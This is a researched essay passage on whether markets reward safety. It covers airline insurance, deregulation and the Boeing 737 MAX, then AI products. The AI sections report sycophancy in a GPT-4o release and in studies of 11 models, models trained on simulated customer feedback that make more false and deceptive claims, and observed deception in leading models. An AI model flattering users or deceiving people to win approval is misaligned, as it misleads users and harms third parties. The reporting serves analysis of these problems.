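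According to Rose, Mitchell and Maloney estimated that in the five years after a crash for which the airline was at fault, its extra liability premiums totaled about 90 percent of one year's pre-crash premium, an average increase of 18 percent a year. Including higher premiums for insuring the aircraft themselves, the increase came to about $10 million in 1990 dollars, which is the third to a half of the lost share value mentioned earlier. The estimate for aircraft insurance is less reliable because it changes a lot with the statistical model.

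Ten million dollars is small next to what insurers can lose. An American Airlines crash in New York in November 2001 cost insurers about $225 million, which Rosenkrans calls the largest recent loss in aviation insurance. After adjusting for inflation, the average premium increase would repay about 6 percent of that. Insurers have to recover the rest from premiums in general, including those of airlines that did not crash. An airline that crashes therefore pays for only a small part of the loss through higher premiums.

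Insurers can also learn little about a small airline's risk from its past losses. Paul Hayes of the aviation data company Ascend said that most airlines are small, and that 90 percent have no loss in any five-year period. Their managers may never have experienced a serious accident.

Insurers can instead set conditions. Rosenkrans's best example comes from business jets in the early 1960s, when pilots often died practicing emergencies in real aircraft. Some chief pilots thought they were too experienced to need training in the new flight simulators. Insurers demanded it anyway, and charged very high premiums or refused cover to companies that did not comply. By 2007, a company that operated jets without simulator training was effectively uninsurable. But airlines had already started using simulators more, so the example is weaker evidence that insurers made airlines safer.

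Airline insurers intervene most in developing countries, where standards vary most. The lead insurer may hire an expert to inspect the airline, require it to make the recommended changes and threaten to cancel its cover if it refuses. But Brown admitted that an airline rejected by one insurer can often find another, perhaps at a very high price. Some airlines fly with little or no insurance, but then they cannot meet the requirements for flying to North America or Europe.

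Airlines pay the full cost of many minor accidents because their insurance has a deductible, the part of each loss that the airline must cover itself. Researchers examined 274 ground accidents from 2001 to 2004, such as damage to parked aircraft, and found that all but one cost less than the deductible. The average loss was $250,000. Insurance barely weakens the airline's incentive to prevent these accidents.

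It is hard to tell whether airline insurance has had what Trout calls a net regulatory effect, with insurers' efforts outweighing moral hazard. Insurers have clearly changed some practices, but almost every major airline is insured, so there are too few uninsured airlines for a good comparison.

### Why these claims are manageable

Courts and insurers can handle airline crashes partly because it is easy to tell who was harmed and whom they can sue. The airline has a list of passengers. The main defendants are usually the airline and perhaps a manufacturer, though the US Department of Justice notes that victims sometimes sue the federal government too. Under the Montreal Convention, families must sue within two years, so insurers soon know how many claims they face.

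Government investigators also look for the cause of a crash, which helps courts decide who was at fault and helps insurers judge future risks. Insurers wanted such investigations from the start. In 1920 A. McDougald, addressing American actuaries, called for prompt investigation and publication of the findings. Insurers did not yet have dependable data, so he expected them to set somewhat arbitrary premiums by analogy with other risks. By the 1990s they had enough experience to expect a catastrophic loss somewhere in the world every 18 to 24 months.

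The number of seats limits the number of passengers who can die, and so the size of most claims. In late 2004, liability to passengers in one fatal accident could reach up to $1.5 billion, according to Rosenkrans. Many airlines could not pay that much alone, but a group of insurers can share the liability and pass part of it to reinsurers, which insure other insurers.

### When the insurers withdrew

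The attacks of September 11, 2001, broke this pattern. Hijackers crashed three airliners into buildings, and most of the victims were on the ground. The Congressional Research Service puts the aviation losses at about $5.6 billion, adjusted for inflation.

Airlines insured themselves against war and terrorism separately from ordinary accidents. Before the September 11 attacks, insurers treated this coverage as a minor addition to the main policy and charged about 2 cents per passenger, according to FlightGlobal. At that price, they would have needed premiums from more than 200 billion passengers to cover the losses from that one day. Terrorism on this scale was a tail risk, a very unlikely event that causes very large losses, and insurers charged little for it because they had rarely paid for anything like it.

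The policies let insurers cancel war-risk cover with seven days' notice, and on September 17 they did. This left each airline with $50 million of cover, though many thought $1.5 billion was necessary. Wastnage reported that this could ground flights because airports and leasing companies required more cover. Insurers offered replacement policies, but Air France calculated that the new rates would raise its insurance costs tenfold, according to Insurance Journal (2001).

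Insurers were much more willing to cover passengers than bystanders. They offered Qantas up to $2 billion of war-risk cover per event for passengers, but only $50 million for people and property on the ground. The number of people on board still limited passenger claims, but the September 11 attacks had shown that damage on the ground might have no such limit.

To keep airlines flying, governments provided the missing cover free or at no more than its old price, FlightGlobal reports. New laws also limited airlines' liability for ground damage in such attacks to $100 million, and governments took responsibility for claims above that. When private insurers returned to the American market before the end of 2001, they initially asked for over $3 per passenger. Airlines preferred the government's cheaper cover, and the head of the insurer AIG complained that this cover was keeping private companies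 from competing.

The American program lasted far longer than the emergency. In January 2014 it still covered airlines carrying 99 percent of the country's passenger traffic. It had no deductible, and the law capped premiums below the cost of the risk, so airlines bore less of that risk than under a normal private policy. Many switched to private insurers that year as prices fell. But a 2012 European study cited by the Congressional Research Service had found that private insurers readily covered terrorist damage to passengers and aircraft but still limited their cover for people on the ground.

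## How much of aviation's safety record did the market produce?

Passengers avoid an airline only briefly after most crashes, and insurers pay most of the claims. Yet flying has become steadily safer for more than half a century. Arnold Barnett, the MIT professor who studied bookings on the DC-10, tracks this by a passenger's chance of dying on a flight. MIT News' *Study* gives the worldwide results of his 2024 paper with Jan Reig Torra, which counts accidents and deliberate attacks.

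| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk to airline passengers has fallen by about 7 percent a year, roughly halving every decade. A passenger in 2018–2022 was about 39 times safer than one in 1968–1977.

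IATA (2026) counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, which killed 394 people on board, compared with a five-year average of six accidents and 198 deaths. The Air India crash at Ahmedabad and the collision over Washington caused more than three quarters of the 2025 deaths. Because one disaster can greatly change a year's total, the five-year accident rate is a better guide. It improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. That is slower than the halving every decade that Barnett found, but the measures differ, since IATA's rate counts each fatal accident equally, however many people it kills.

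Safety also varies between countries. Barnett sorts countries into three groups by their safety records. In the first two, which include the United States, Europe, China, India and Brazil, about one boarding in 80 million ended in death in 2018–2022. In the third group, the rate was 36.5 times that of the first. Airlines in all three groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so better aircraft can't explain the whole difference. Regulators, airports, pilot training, passengers' incomes and the compensation that victims' families can claim also differ.

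### What happened when fares were free

When Congress let American airlines choose their own fares and routes in 1978, it left the FAA's safety rules in place, which gave economists a natural experiment. Accidents should have risen above their earlier trend if price competition makes airlines cut corners on safety, but might have fallen below it if the fear of losing customers makes them careful. Deregulation may have strengthened that fear, since Borenstein and Zimmerman found that passengers began to avoid airlines after crashes only once airlines could set their own fares.

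Rose extended the downward trend in accident rates from 1955–1977 and found that later rates stayed close to it. Rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, but four years are too few to tell a real change from chance.

Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn sorted accidents by cause to look for problems that the total could hide. An airline that neglected maintenance should have had more equipment failures, and one that hired cheaper pilots or overworked them should have had more pilot errors. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, established airlines' accidents per million departures fell by 54 percent. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 percent, and those that began with a pilot's error fell by at least 54 percent. Another economist, Kennet, examined the histories of 42 jet engines. After 1978, airlines waited longer between maintenance shop visits, but engines were no more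 likely to shut down. The airlines seem to have saved money without making flying more dangerous.

New airlines are harder to judge. Barnett and Higgins calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight in 1979–1986 was one in 11.8 million on established airlines and one in 870,000 on 19 airlines that had started flying jets after deregulation. But the higher risk reflects only three accidents that killed passengers, each at a different airline. Most studies that count all accidents, including nonfatal ones, find new airlines no worse than old ones. One found that new airlines had about half as many accidents, perhaps because regulators watched them more closely.

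The experiment shows that airlines can compete hard on price without becoming less safe, at least while a regulator enforces minimum standards. It can't show what they would have done without those standards, because Congress never removed them. Competition may also have made airlines less careful by pushing them to cut costs and more careful by giving passengers new freedom to switch airlines, with the two effects canceling out.

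Cheaper fares may also have saved lives by persuading people to fly instead of drive. One study estimated that deregulation prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose finds this implausibly high, because it would mean most of the growth in air travel came from people giving up car trips. But even a fifth of that estimate would be over 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers killed on U.S. airlines in any of the ten years before Rose wrote. The market would deserve credit for those lives even though no airline had become more careful.

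### New rules for small airlines

Commuter airlines, which mostly flew small propeller aircraft to smaller towns, had looser safety rules than jet airlines. In 1978, the FAA also tightened its requirements for their pilots, training and maintenance, and specified for the first time what equipment their aircraft had to carry. The commuter airlines' passenger death rate fell by more than half from 1970–78 to 1979–85. Most of the improvement was in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the new rules were meant to prevent.

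Rose calls the apparent effect of the new rules dramatic, but commuter airlines might have improved considerably without them. Over the same years, established jet airlines cut their accident rate by 54 percent without a comparable change in their rules, and their accidents from equipment failure and pilot error also fell sharply. The comparison is inexact because the commuter figure measures deaths per passenger and the jet figure measures accidents per departure. Even so, it is hard to credit the new rules with all of the commuter airlines' improvement.

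Commuter airlines in the network of Allegheny, a jet airline later called USAir, matched the jet airlines' safety record from 1970 to 1980, mostly before the rules changed. Allegheny may have insisted on higher standards because a commuter crash would have hurt its own reputation. If so, that concern improved safety where a large company had a name to protect, but much of the commuter industry remained far more dangerous.

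### Do poorer airlines have more accidents?

An airline that is short of money may postpone repairs or cut training. In a 1990 study of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986, Rose compared each airline's operating margin, the share of its revenue left after operating costs, with its accidents in the following year. A rise of five percentage points, for example from 5 to 10 percent, was associated with about 5 percent fewer accidents and over 15 percent fewer fatal accidents.

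The connection was mainly at small and mid-size airlines. For the smallest in the sample, the same rise in margin went with about 20 percent fewer reported incidents, which are less serious than accidents. For the largest, higher profits went with more incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines can borrow more easily in bad years, that the public knows more about their safety and that the FAA watches them more closely. The first two explanations involve markets and the third involves regulators, and her data can't separate them.

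Savage reports that a later study by Raghavan and Rhoades covered 12 major and 18 regional American airlines from 1980 to 2002. More profitable airlines again had fewer accidents, but for the major airlines the relationship could have been due to chance.

Dionne and colleagues got stranger results from 120 Canadian airlines between 1976 and 1987. Profit margins made no clear difference at large airlines, while small airlines with higher margins had more accidents. A small airline might earn a higher margin because it spends less on safety, and the study found that small airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents. Airlines that owed more than they owned had worse safety records than solvent ones, but among solvent small airlines, those with more debt were safer.

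The result for insolvent airlines fits the economic argument that an airline has less reason to protect future profits it doesn't expect to earn. An airline close to bankruptcy saves money today by neglecting maintenance, and if a crash follows, it may no longer exist to bear the cost. Savage also describes a less cynical version, in which managers cut spending to survive until business improves. It remains uncertain whether financial trouble causes accidents, because accidents also reduce profits and bad management can cause both accidents and losses.

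### Why airlines don't advertise safety

The main American airlines have statistically indistinguishable safety records and rarely mention safety in their advertising, although companies usually try to differ from their rivals because similar products force them to compete on price. In Savage's model of two airlines on one route, they would earn most by offering very different levels of safety, with the safer airline charging more.

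Passengers can easily compare fares, schedules and legroom, so airlines compete on those. Safety is much harder to judge. Even a close look at an airline's training and maintenance would not reveal the chance of a crash, because an accident usually requires several precautions to fail at once.

Airlines don't advertise that they have fewer crashes than a competitor, because they consider it unseemly and because it might frighten people away from flying altogether. Savage notes that at best they hint at their safety, for example by mentioning how experienced their mechanics are. Safety rules also reduce the differences in safety between airlines by forbidding the cheapest and most dangerous service, which some passengers might otherwise choose.

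Savage mentions exceptions. On routes between rich and poor countries, airlines with very different safety records compete for the same passengers. On some American routes, large jets compete with smaller regional ones that passengers consider less safe, rightly or not. He knew of no study measuring whether airlines that seem less safe have to charge less.

Passengers care about safety even though airlines don't advertise it. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people about 30 common risks, and commercial flying scored highest for dread, well above handguns and motorcycles. People thought a crash would certainly be fatal and that they could do nothing to save themselves. Savage argues that a market should supply a great deal of safety when customers fear an accident this much, and finds it unsurprising that aviation is the safest way to travel.

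This is a good argument for the market, but it applies better to the industry than to any one airline. Fear can spread from one airline to others, so each has a reason to want its competitors to be safe, but it can't make them safer by improving its own maintenance.

### Rules that the industry wanted

Aviation industry leaders urged Congress to pass the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the Department of Commerce began to license pilots and certify aircraft. They believed aviation could not reach its commercial potential unless the federal government raised and enforced safety standards. Their motive was profit, so the market was partly responsible for these rules. But they evidently did not think competition alone would make flying safe enough to attract customers.

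Airlines also cooperate on safety voluntarily. In the late 1990s, the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study accident and incident data and agree on precautions. They aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 percent in ten years. The FAA reports that the risk fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the team's work. Incidents are far more common than crashes, so airlines that pool their data can discover a danger before it kills anyone. Sharing this data is easier because airlines don't compete for customers on safety.

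IATA audits airlines and requires its members to pass. In 2025, airlines on the audit program's register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, while other airlines had 2.55. The audits may have made airlines safer, but an airline that was already careful is also more likely to pass one.

Investigation lets the whole industry learn from one company's accident. How much this helps is hard to measure because countries investigate so unevenly. IATA found that for accidents from 2019 to 2023, governments completed only 63 percent of the reports that an international treaty requires. Africa had both the lowest completion rate, 19 percent, and the highest accident rate. Elsewhere, a higher completion rate didn't reliably go with a lower accident rate. Russia and its neighbors in the Commonwealth of Independent States completed 81 percent of reports, the most of any region, but had over ten times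 the accident rate of North Asia, which completed 67 percent. A region can still learn from other countries' reports, so this comparison can't show that investigation is unimportant.

Barnett attributes the long improvement in safety to technology such as collision-avoidance systems, to extensive training, and to the work of the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents. These causes are difficult to separate. For example, engineers invented collision-avoidance systems, but in 1987 Congress ordered American airlines to install them. The market also produced some safety as a by-product. Airlines bought jets because they were faster and cheaper to run, and jet engines turned out to be much more reliable than the piston engines they replaced.

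For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a 2020 report for the University of California, Berkeley, Will Hunt interviewed aviation experts to find out whether companies were lowering their safety standards to adopt AI before their rivals. He found little evidence of this race to the bottom, and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Companies were investing in common standards and in research on making AI reliable, but hesitated to use it where a failure could cause a crash. Hunt attributes this partly to aviation's extensive safety regulation. A company gains little by finishing an unsafe system first if a regulator has to approve the system before anyone can use it.

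That protection depends on how good the approval process is. The month after Hunt's report appeared, a congressional committee published its findings on the Boeing 737 MAX, a model that had passed the process before two of the planes crashed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with engines that used less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing responded within weeks by launching the 737 MAX, which put larger, more efficient engines on a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Updating the old aircraft was quicker and cheaper than designing a new one. Lion Air of Indonesia ordered 201 MAX jets that November as part of a $22 billion deal, and the MAX sold faster than any earlier Boeing jet.

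*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most detailed account of what went wrong. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using about 600,000 pages of records. They concluded that financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo led Boeing to cut costs, protect its schedule and avoid slowing production, which sometimes endangered passengers.

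The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down if it was pointing too high. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down in normal flight, and do it again after the pilots had corrected it.

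Boeing employees saw the danger. In December 2015, an engineer raised concerns about MCAS relying on a single sensor. In June 2016, employees discussed what faulty readings would do and whether pilots could keep control if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing dismissed these concerns or did too little about them. It assumed that pilots would react quickly. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, but one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic."

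Boeing also wanted to spare its customers the cost of training. It designed the MAX so that pilots of older 737s could switch to it without simulator training, and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. The airlines' desire to avoid this cost gave Boeing a reason to make MCAS seem unimportant, even though airlines are expert buyers who might be expected to insist on safety more effectively than passengers can.

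#### What the FAA and the pilots knew

The FAA lets some Boeing employees act on its behalf in certifying aircraft. In 2013, one of these employees agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing feature, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety or tell pilots that it existed. It also did not tell the FAA about the ten-second test, though it had no legal duty to do so. It knowingly delivered aircraft whose alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work.

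According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favor. In a draft survey, 49 percent of the FAA employees who responded said they did not believe the agency would address safety concerns. Yet the FAA's internal review after the first crash found that Boeing had complied with FAA regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

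#### Two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out how to cut power to the control that was moving the nose, and the aircraft landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention that the crew had cut the power. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft and counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

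Boeing kept selling the aircraft. Investors were not alarmed for long, and the company's share price reached a record high at the start of March 2019. On March 10, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, again after a faulty sensor had activated MCAS. The crash killed all 157 people on board, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

Boeing lost about 11 percent of its market value in the next two trading days. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft, and the FAA followed on March 13. U.S. airlines could not carry passengers on it again until late 2020.

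#### What Boeing has paid

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions. In May 2024, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate program to prevent fraud, according to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit.

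Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal, partly because it included a diversity requirement. Fortune (2025) reports that the resulting delay helped Boeing. After six more months of negotiation and a change of president, prosecutors dropped the guilty plea and signed an agreement not to prosecute. In return, Boeing promised another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. The agreement also let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025).

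O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he thought he had no power to refuse. Insurance Journal quotes his view that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public." The appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court refused in May to rehear it.

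The two agreements with prosecutors created compensation funds of $500 million and $444.5 million. Payments from the second fund were about to begin in September 2026, more than seven years after the second crash (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). Together the funds average about $2.7 million for each person who died.

Families also sued Boeing, and most settled before a verdict. Juries have made much larger awards to some of the others:

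- In November 2025, a jury awarded over $28 million to the estate of Shikha Garg. Interest increases this to about $35.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Crash Victim’s Estate Awarded $28 Million by Chicago Jury* (2025).
- In May 2026, another jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old who worked for a global nonprofit, as Yamat (2026) reports. The court had dismissed claims for punitive damages, which exist to punish a company beyond the harm it caused. The Miami Herald says that the family's lawyers plan to appeal.
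- In August 2026, a third jury awarded $29 million to the family of an Irish-born United Nations employee, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026).

Boeing lost far more money from the grounding of its aircraft. In January 2020, it estimated the cost at $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation for airlines. The total is about 20 times as much as the two victim funds. Supporters of market incentives can fairly point out that few courts or regulators would have imposed so large a fine. The losses also led Boeing to redesign MCAS to use both sensors and not to activate repeatedly, and to recommend the simulator training it had worked hard to avoid, which it did in January 2020.

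But most of this penalty arose because governments grounded the aircraft, as the FAA had grounded the DC-10 in 1979. Boeing's shares recovered from the first crash while the MAX was still flying, so passengers and investors probably would not have imposed a similar penalty on their own.

The penalty also came too late to affect the design. Even a 1 percent chance of losing $18.6 billion is worth $186 million to avoid, so D in Savage's formula was large enough to justify a lot of prevention. Boeing's managers did not act on that calculation because they had assumed pilots would cope if MCAS failed. As they made these decisions, customers were rewarding them with record orders. By the time of the first crash, the chief engineer and the general manager of the MAX program had both moved to other jobs at Boeing.

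## Do AI customers reward safe products?

Many AI failures hurt the customer who paid for the product. If a chatbot invents a refund policy, the shop using it has to deal with angry shoppers. If a coding agent deletes a client's files, the client has to restore them and may switch to another developer's agent. Preventing failures like these makes a model a better product, so a developer can make money by selling a safer one.

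In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend this argument to more dangerous failures. They expect organizations to trust an AI system with important work only after it has done less important work reliably. In one example, a robot is told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let a similar system make important decisions.

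This process catches failures that show up early, but a system could behave well in tests and then cause harm once it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but they see it as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it.

### Who pays for a safer model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes mathematically how customers' losses could lead a developer to make its model safer. The customers are deployers, businesses that build the developer's model into their own products or operations. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies use the same chatbot, and an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking.

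The model has four steps:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give its AI.
2. Each deployer negotiates a fee with the developer.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

Tsoy measures safety training by the amount of data it uses. If the developer uses n examples and a deployer adds k of its own, the deployer's cost per sale is

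c = a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained AI, b reflects how expensive accidents are, and β reflects how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general examples help a travel agency less than examples from its own business.

Let A be the profit a deployer loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit, and λ the price of one more training example. The deployer adds examples until the next one costs as much as it saves, as the airline does in Savage's formula:

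βbA/N^(β+1) = λ, so N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Competition raises A. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take customers from other agencies. If the agencies made decisions together to maximize their total profit, they would spend less on safety, because customers moving from one agency to another would not count as a gain. Tsoy's formulas imply that competition multiplies A by (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ), where m is the number of deployers and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five deployers, γ = 0.5 and β = 1, A is 2.3 times as large and each deployer chooses an N about 53 percent higher.

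More competitors don't always make AI safer, because each deployer then has fewer sales to cover its training costs. With the same invented numbers, going from two deployers to five lowers the N each chooses by about 17 percent.

The developer has a weaker incentive to make the AI safe. Tsoy assumes that it doesn't pay for accidents or lose its reputation over them, so it gains from safety only because deployers will pay more for a safer AI. It shares that gain with them in negotiations but pays the whole cost of its own training. Suppose the developer gets half the gain through a flat subscription fee, ρ is 0.5, and deployers also do some training. The developer then uses only about a quarter as many training examples as would maximize the industry's profit. The deployers would be better off if they all paid the developer to do more training, but each one negotiates separately.

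In that example, the deployers make up the difference with their own training, so the final products are just as safe, but the deployers waste money by each doing similar work. If deployers add no training, the developer's underinvestment can make the products less safe.

The model covers minor errors that become predictably rarer with more training data, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Some of the pressure for safety in the model comes from regulators, because a deployer's losses from an accident include fines as well as damage to its reputation. Deployers in the model also know how much they lose from accidents and how much training would help, while real buyers often don't.

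### The lesson of self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that safety pays comes from four companies working on self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record, while Cruise expanded more aggressively and had a worse one. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as testers. Uber had to sell its unit, and Cruise was due to close in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes, and that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its license.

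Four companies are a small sample, and Tesla doesn't clearly fit the pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it remained to be seen how much Tesla's attitude to safety would hurt the company. According to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Tesla now runs robotaxis in Austin and other parts of Texas.

Regulators took away Cruise's license. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise also had to recall its cars after an accident in 2023, and that it agreed the next year to recall 1,200 because federal regulators were worried about sudden braking. Robotaxis can also hit pedestrians, who may not be customers and so can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. The case shows that unsafe companies can fail when a regulator can stop them from operating, but it is little evidence of what passengers would have done.

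It is also unusually easy to see who caused a crash. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* lists crashes by month and company, including a Pony.ai car that hit a sign in October 2021 and a TuSimple truck that hit a concrete barrier in April 2022. Passengers would still struggle to compare companies. Noema used only Waymo's figures because no other company publishes enough detail about its crashes and the miles it drives. Waymo itself once recalled the software on all its vehicles and suspended highway driving.

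Narayanan and Kapoor write that companies in many industries, including early aviation, have competed by cutting corners on safety, because customers could not easily judge how safe a product was and other people bore much of the harm. In their view, this stops once regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause, so they don't claim that customers alone can keep an industry safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media, where it is very hard to prove that a company's recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Social media companies have arguably neglected safety, and the market did not stop them. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media. A chatbot that gives personal advice seems closer to social media, because a user may never find out that the advice was bad.

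### When users like the hazard

Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI model flatters people or agrees with them too much. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

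OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to give more answers like those that score well. For this version, it added a score based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

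Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. But it did well in automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, the company had realized that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

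OpenAI fixed the problem within days, after monitoring that included user feedback, and promised to block future releases that behaved badly, even if they did well in user trials. So the company had reasons to act, perhaps including its reputation. But users' approval had persuaded it to release the unsafe version despite its own experts' doubts.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer sycophantic answers. The study first gave 11 leading models requests for advice and other messages about what people had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49 percent more often than humans did. For 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

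The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an answer that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments. People nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more, and rated themselves about 13 percent more likely to return with similar questions.

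Sycophancy can hurt users, and Cheng and colleagues mention cases linking it to delusions, self-harm and suicide. It can also hurt the other person in a conflict, who may never get an apology. That person isn't the chatbot's customer, so this harm is an externality. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem.

The experiments may exaggerate people's preference for sycophancy, because they compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version. Participants also had only one conversation before saying they would return, and the experiments didn't track whether they did. People who use a chatbot for months might come to distrust one that always agrees with them.

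Better information might not help much. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford (2026) that users know models flatter them. But participants often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair." In one experiment, people trusted an answer less when told it came from an AI, yet it influenced them just as much.

### Training a model to win customers

OpenAI used customer feedback as one signal among many. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models almost entirely on such feedback. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news.

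El and Zou had a model write two versions of each message. GPT-4o mini then played 20 different customers, voters or social media users, who commented on both versions and chose one. The model learned to imitate the winning version under one training method, and also to predict the comments under the other. El and Zou then tested the trained models on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to check their messages for false or harmful content.

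In the paper's summary, sales rose 6.3 percent with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, votes rose 4.9 percent with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric, and engagement rose 7.5 percent with 188.6 percent more disinformation. But the two sales figures come from different training methods, and the election figures combine different models. The table instead shows each model's success alongside that same model's false claims, using the second training method throughout.

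| Task | Model | Share of contests won against its untrained version | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

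False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model wrote that a smartwatch case was made of silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. In the sixth case, Llama became both more popular and more accurate on social media.

The increases are small in absolute terms, and false claims can't explain most of the models' success. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose by only 0.3 percentage points, while its win rate was 5.9 points above 50%. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won a sale, the rest of the improvement would have to come from better writing or something else that El and Zou did not measure. The results are weak evidence that lying increases sales, but they show that training a model to please customers can make it less honest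 as a side effect.

The simulated customers had little chance to punish dishonesty. They saw the two pitches but not the true product description, and they never received the product. A real buyer who got a case made of a different material than the pitch claimed could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who didn't receive a product either. These people chose the trained Llama's pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

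### Do customers and investors react to AI incidents?

Economists could partly answer this question by measuring how many customers leave after an AI incident, as they have for airlines. Few such measurements exist for incidents in 2025 and 2026. For example, OpenAI's figure of 500 million weekly users shows how many people the sycophantic version of ChatGPT could have reached, but not whether any left because of it.

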